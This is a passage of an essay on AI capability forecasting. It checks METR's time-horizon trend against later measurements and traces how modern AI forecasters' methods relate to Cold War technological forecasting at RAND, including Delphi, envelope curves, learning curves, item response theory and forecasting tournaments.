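Anyone can check METR's trend with a short calculation. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and METR's January 2026 table gives it a time horizon of 121 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 295 days later. At the 207-day doubling time that METR had published in 2025, that is 295/207 = 1.43 doublings, and

121 × 2^1.43 ≈ 325 minutes.

METR reported 719 minutes, or 2.2 times as much. The next table repeats the forecast with the other growth rates in METR's 2025 paper.

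| Doubling time used | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 240 days (slow end of METR's interval) | 284 minutes |
| 207 days (all leading models since 2019) | 325 minutes |
| 166 days (fast end of METR's interval) | 415 minutes |
| 143 days (models of 2024 only) | 506 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 719 minutes |

Every forecast was too low. The one that started the fit in 2024 came closest, which supports the view that progress had sped up. The 719 minutes lie far outside the range implied by METR's interval, which accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with the same yearly shock of one doubling as before, gives a typical error of about 0.95 doublings for a forecast this long, so the actual error of 1.15 doublings was not unusual.

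METR measured o3's 121 minutes before its March 2026 correction and Opus 4.6's 719 minutes after it. If the correction lowered o3's figure by the maximum 20%, the forecast falls from 325 to 260 minutes and the shortfall grows from 2.2-fold to 2.8-fold. The uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 measurement is a bigger problem. The measurement's 95% interval starts at 5.3 hours (318 minutes), so the 325-minute forecast is just inside it, and this single comparison can't show that the old trend has broken.

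### Who checks, and how far ahead

AI forecasters check their forecasts far more often than Kahn or Helmer did. The AI Futures Project graded the forecasts in *AI 2027* ten months after publishing it and again six months later, and Metaculus scores its members whenever a question closes. Individuals do this too. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post, grades other people's forecasts, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year ("mostly false"). *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its writer's own ten predictions for the year five months early, after a January forecast of time horizons had proved too cautious by March.

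Independent checking is patchier. Epoch and Asterisk checked surveys that other groups had run, and Second Thoughts reviewed *AI 2027* from outside, but these were occasional efforts by people who mostly belong to the same circles as the forecasters. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the Mullins study and employed Muehlhauser, was also a major funder of AI forecasting. No outside body scores all the groups' forecasts by one published rule, the approach Kott and Perconti recommended for military technology.

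The outcomes of the predictions are also correlated. When AI improves faster than expected, coding scores, revenue and time horizons tend to exceed their forecasts together, so fifteen graded predictions may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

Nearly all of these checks cover forecasts of one to seven years. The forecasts that matter most to policy give dates for AI that can replace researchers or most workers, and benchmark results can't settle those, even indirectly. In the survey that Epoch AI checked, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Epoch points out that two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when such AI will arrive, because they differ over how much a high score reveals about the ability to do real work. Lifland and the founders of Mechanize disagree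 in roughly this way, so an accurate forecast of next year's benchmarks would not show which of them is right.

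## Who cited whom, and by what routes the methods travelled

Few outsiders check AI forecasts, but AI forecasters could still learn from the mistakes of Cold War technology forecasting by reading about them. Their reference lists give some evidence of whether they have done that reading. Relevant citations would include Lenz, Ayres, Martino, Jantsch, Helmer, Dalkey and Linstone, who built the older field; Sackman and Ascher, who criticised it; and Linstone's journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

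### Four reference lists

Four influential works suit this test because they publish full reference lists and use different methods. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) measured the growth of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's time horizon, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a Delphi panel. Four hand-picked papers can't show how often AI forecasters in general cite the older field.

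| Work | Method | Older forecasters or journal cited | Main sources credited for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Time horizon and trend extrapolation | None | Ngo, Carlsmith, Cotra, item response theory |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Trend extrapolation of training compute | None | OpenAI's compute study |
| Ho and colleagues | Index of many benchmarks | None | Item response theory |
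| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Delphi | Helmer, Linstone, four articles in the journal | RAND, the 1975 Delphi handbook, later Delphi studies |

METR's paper cites 52 works, the oldest a 2001 textbook on item response theory. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of rating AI by the length of human tasks to Richard Ngo, who proposed it online in 2023, and to earlier reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. They don't cite Moore's 1965 article, although Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart to Moore's law.

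The reference list in Sevilla and colleagues goes back to 1958, a year before Lenz's thesis, but only because the data include early AI programs. The Lenz in the list is a developer of a 2021 language model, not the author of the thesis. The one classic source on technological growth is Moore's article, cited for a doubling every two years, although Moore didn't give that figure until 1975.

Several other influential forecasts were published online and credit their sources mainly through links. They include Cotra's report on biological anchors, the timelines supplement to *AI 2027* and OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). A missing name in these is even weaker evidence that someone had no influence than it is in an academic paper, because bloggers seldom list their background reading.

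### The study that did cite RAND

Some AI forecasters do draw on the older field, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues are a clear example. They trace Delphi to RAND, cite Helmer's 1967 paper on it, and say that the handbook Linstone edited with Murray Turoff influenced their questionnaire. They also name *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* as the leading academic outlet for technology forecasting and note that it has published few broad studies of AI. They suggest that AI may be harder to model than other technologies.

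Even here, part of the method came through intermediaries. The two-stage design resembles those of a 2005 study of research priorities in school counselling and a 2006 study by school nurses in Florida, both of which the paper cites. By then Delphi had spread widely through health care and education, where organisers used it to agree on priorities instead of dates. For trend extrapolation, the paper cites a general textbook on forecasting and managing technology, first published in 1991.

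The lead author's background may explain the difference. Ross Gruetzemacher wrote his doctoral thesis on forecasting transformative AI at Auburn University and has since taught in a business school. Business schools were among the first places outside the armed forces to adopt technological forecasting. The compute study came mostly from researchers in university departments and research centres concerned with mathematics, computing or AI policy, where they were less likely to come across Martino's textbook.

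The Delphi study cites 105 works, including later reviews of the method's accuracy and work by its inventors, but nothing by Sackman or Ascher. A reader who followed its references would learn how to run a panel and find some evidence that panels work, but would miss Sackman's RAND report, which argued that people should stop using the method.

### Moore's law and its popularisers

Most AI forecasters probably first learned about exponential trends through Moore's law. It reached them as common knowledge, and its details changed along the way. OpenAI's *AI and compute* originally gave Moore's law a doubling time of 18 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. At that rate, compute would have grown 12-fold over the period OpenAI studied. The current version of the post gives a doubling time of two years.

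Moore never gave 18 months as the doubling time for components. The figure is usually attributed to David House, an Intel executive, who estimated how quickly chip performance would double with more and faster transistors. The mistake hardly mattered compared with a 300,000-fold increase in compute, but anyone who had read Moore's articles would have avoided it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought envelope curves to a wide public. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he plotted how much computing power a thousand dollars had bought since about 1900, from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Like Ayres in the 1960s, he expected new technologies to keep replacing ones that reached their limits. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar chart in 1988 to estimate when computers would match the brain, and Cotra's report makes the same kind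 of calculation much more carefully.

The popular version of envelope-curve forecasting mostly left out the failures. Kurzweil's readers learned about envelope curves from computing, where they have worked for a century. Hetman's report on forecasting methods also included the aircraft speed curves, which later did badly.

### Learning curves

A second route began in aircraft factories and passed through a different part of RAND. Military planners used Theodore Wright's cost curve for aeroplanes to estimate how much labour an order would need. Around 1950 the RAND economist Armen Alchian tested it on factories from the Second World War. He fitted a curve to each factory's past output and used it to predict the labour needed for later aircraft. His predictions were off by about 25% on average.

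Another economist who worked with RAND, Kenneth Arrow, brought Wright's finding into the theory of economic growth in 1962. The modern studies by Nagy, Farmer, Lafond and others continue this line of work. They also overlap with the older field, since Lafond, Farmer and colleagues published a 2018 paper on forecasting with learning curves in Linstone's journal.

Some AI forecasters have used this research. The 2016 AI Impacts survey cites Farmer and Lafond for evidence that many technologies improve regularly, in discussing whether there is reason to expect AI experts to foresee AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Nagy's study. The three measurement papers in the table cite neither work, although they report fitted trends of the kind that these economists had tested on dozens of technologies.

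This route would have been especially useful to METR because economists had been measuring the errors of their extrapolations since Alchian, and Farmer and Lafond had turned such measurements into a formula for forecast error.

### Psychometrics

METR and Epoch acknowledge that they draw on educational testing. Frederic Lord, who worked for an American testing company, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch laid the foundations of item response theory in the 1950s. In the late 1950s the statistician Allan Birnbaum replaced the bell-shaped curve in Lord's model with the logistic one, which made the calculations easier. He did this work for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine.

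METR's formula for the time horizon uses the same logistic curve as research on testing people that the Air Force funded in the years when Lenz was writing his thesis on forecasting. The Air Force therefore paid for part of the mathematics behind today's best-known AI chart, but that mathematics reached METR through psychology.

For item response theory, Kwa and colleagues cite two textbooks rather than Lord, Rasch or Birnbaum, and Ho and colleagues cite a web page from Columbia University's school of public health. Hardly anyone would accuse them of rediscovering the theory without credit, because they name the field and a reader can easily find its originators. By the same standard, a forecaster who extrapolates a trend could cite Martino's textbook, or a modern one, without tracing every idea in it to its source.

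Nguyen and Fithian point to a closer ancestor of METR's approach, the Lexile Framework, which American schools use to measure reading. It puts readers and texts on one scale, so a teacher can describe a pupil's ability by the difficulty of the books the pupil can understand. METR similarly describes an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do. Both methods make an abstract score easier to understand by tying it to something familiar.

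Psychometrics also brought a warning similar to one in Cold War technology forecasting. Psychologists ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Nguyen and Fithian used this idea when they checked whether human time was a good guide to difficulty for AI. Martino would have asked much the same question about a figure of merit, but METR's critics didn't need to read him to raise it.

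### From nuclear war to forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute's methods also have a Cold War origin. In 1984 Philip Tetlock joined a National Research Council committee on preventing nuclear war, where experts disagreed about how Soviet leaders would respond to American policy. Few later admitted they had been wrong. Tetlock began asking experts for numerical probabilities and scoring their forecasts against events. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005.

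American intelligence agencies then took up the idea. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, which funds research for them, ran a tournament in which several university-led teams forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team and identified the people they called superforecasters. Many of their volunteers worked in small groups and saw one another's forecasts and reasons, much as Delphi panellists had. Unlike the panellists, they could revise their answers whenever they liked and usually learned within a year whether they had been right.

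IARPA also paid for SciCast, a website run from George Mason University on which volunteers forecast developments in science and technology. The Air Force had wanted something close to this from its experts in the 1950s and 1960s, but SciCast also scored the forecasts.

Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute and co-wrote the report on its persuasion tournament. The use of numerical probabilities and the comparison of specialists with skilled generalists therefore came to the persuasion tournament and LEAP directly from him. The intelligence tournament had short deadlines, but the institute asks about events as far away as 2100, although Tetlock wrote that his experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance about five years ahead.

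RAND eventually returned to group forecasting by the same route. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In 2020, the center opened a public forecasting site called Foretell. The site moved to a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the intelligence agencies, and then to RAND, which Matheny had led since 2022. RAND renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

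Volunteers on the site answer forecasting questions about technology and security, give their reasons, and see the group's forecast. The site scores them once the answers are known. Its design draws more on the tournaments than on Helmer's questionnaires, although RAND ran the first Delphi study seventy years earlier. The site also resembles the network of consoles that Brown, at RAND, expected in 1968.

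### Is it fair to call this rediscovery?

AI forecasters may have rediscovered some earlier methods, but not all of them. Tetlock's tournaments and item response theory reached AI through known people or fields, and Delphi did so partly by direct citation. The main candidates for rediscovery are trend extrapolation and the envelope of record-setting models.

Trend extrapolation is easy to invent independently, and Livingston and Moore both drew trend charts of the technology they worked on. AI also had its own examples. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, from 1995, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, and that extending the line correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. An AI researcher could have learned from that book alone that performance trends are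 worth extrapolating.

Authors also stop citing methods that everybody knows. The METR paper fits its trend by ordinary least squares without citing Adrien-Marie Legendre, who published the method in 1805. Asking experts for dates is an even more ordinary idea, so a survey that does this has no need to cite RAND.

AI forecasters can also fairly claim to have better data. Ho and colleagues fitted their index to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The committee that reviewed the older field for the Defense Department in 1971 found that forecasters often had no reliable data series. More data also allow better tests. The Epoch team simulated AI progress to see whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate random error, the method detected the doubling in two or three months, but it also reported accelerations in 38% of the simulations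 that contained none. The team therefore recommended using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

Better scoring comes more from regular practice than from a new method. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the Brier score in 1950, a year before the first Delphi study. RAND's forecasters could have used it to score any probability forecast once the answer was known, but most of their questions wouldn't have answers for decades. AI forecasters have an advantage because many of their questions have answers within a year.

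This is a good defence of the techniques, but it doesn't cover the older field's track record. Anyone can work out how to draw a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the chart doesn't show how often such lines have failed, by how much, or after how many years. That information is in the older literature, which the three measurement papers do not cite.

### What a missing citation may cost

Forecasters can arrive at the same warnings without the older literature, because they meet the same problems. Hetman advised analysts to find out what was driving a trend before extending it. Ho and colleagues don't cite him, but they caution that their own extrapolation ignores what drives the trend, and they say that slower growth in compute or the automation of AI research could change it. They also tested a forecast made as if in September 2024 and found that it would have been slightly too low,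 probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards.

Sevilla and colleagues similarly cautioned against fitting a line to record-setting models alone, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the fit. Including two of DeepMind's Go programs made the records appear to grow noticeably more slowly after 2015. Forecasters who drew envelope curves in the 1960s had the same problem, so in this case the AI forecasters lost nothing by missing that earlier work.

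METR's error bands are a better example of a possible drawback. Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Like METR's other error bands, this interval doesn't account for future changes in the trend, and the paper doesn't estimate how much wider it should be.

Farmer and Lafond's formula, published in 2016, gives a rough answer. If growth in a typical year is one doubling above or below average, as assumed earlier, a four-year forecast from seven years of data has a typical error of √(4 + 16/7), or about 2.5 doublings. An 80% interval extends 1.28 times that far, or 3.2 doublings, on either side. At METR's long-run pace of about 1.8 doublings a year, this is 1.8 years either way, so the interval should be about three and a half years wide.

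Neglecting Ascher's work may have done more harm to Cotra's biological anchors report. Its biggest error, the rate of algorithmic progress, was the kind of outdated assumption he had warned about in 1978. A forecaster who took that warning seriously would have spent less time choosing between anchors and more time checking the growth rates. But Cotra knew this input was weak, and might have made the same choice after reading him.

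In their Delphi study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues let participants comment anonymously on the summary between rounds, but made this step optional so that fewer people would drop out. They received only two minor comments. Gordon and Helmer had regretted not pressing dissenters harder, and the organisers could have learned from this to ask each participant directly for an objection.

Citing the literature did not protect the older forecasters from error. They knew one another's work well, but Hetman still complained that they had reused the same envelope curves for a decade. Kahn and Wiener could draw on years of RAND's experience, yet they were far too confident about the year 2000. A citation therefore shows at most that a forecaster could have known about a warning.

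Experts in AI forecasting have recommended looking for such warnings. Those on the Delphi panel rated literature reviews above average in importance and the most feasible of all the methods they considered. The organisers advised newcomers to start with a literature review and asked anyone who finished one to send it to them.
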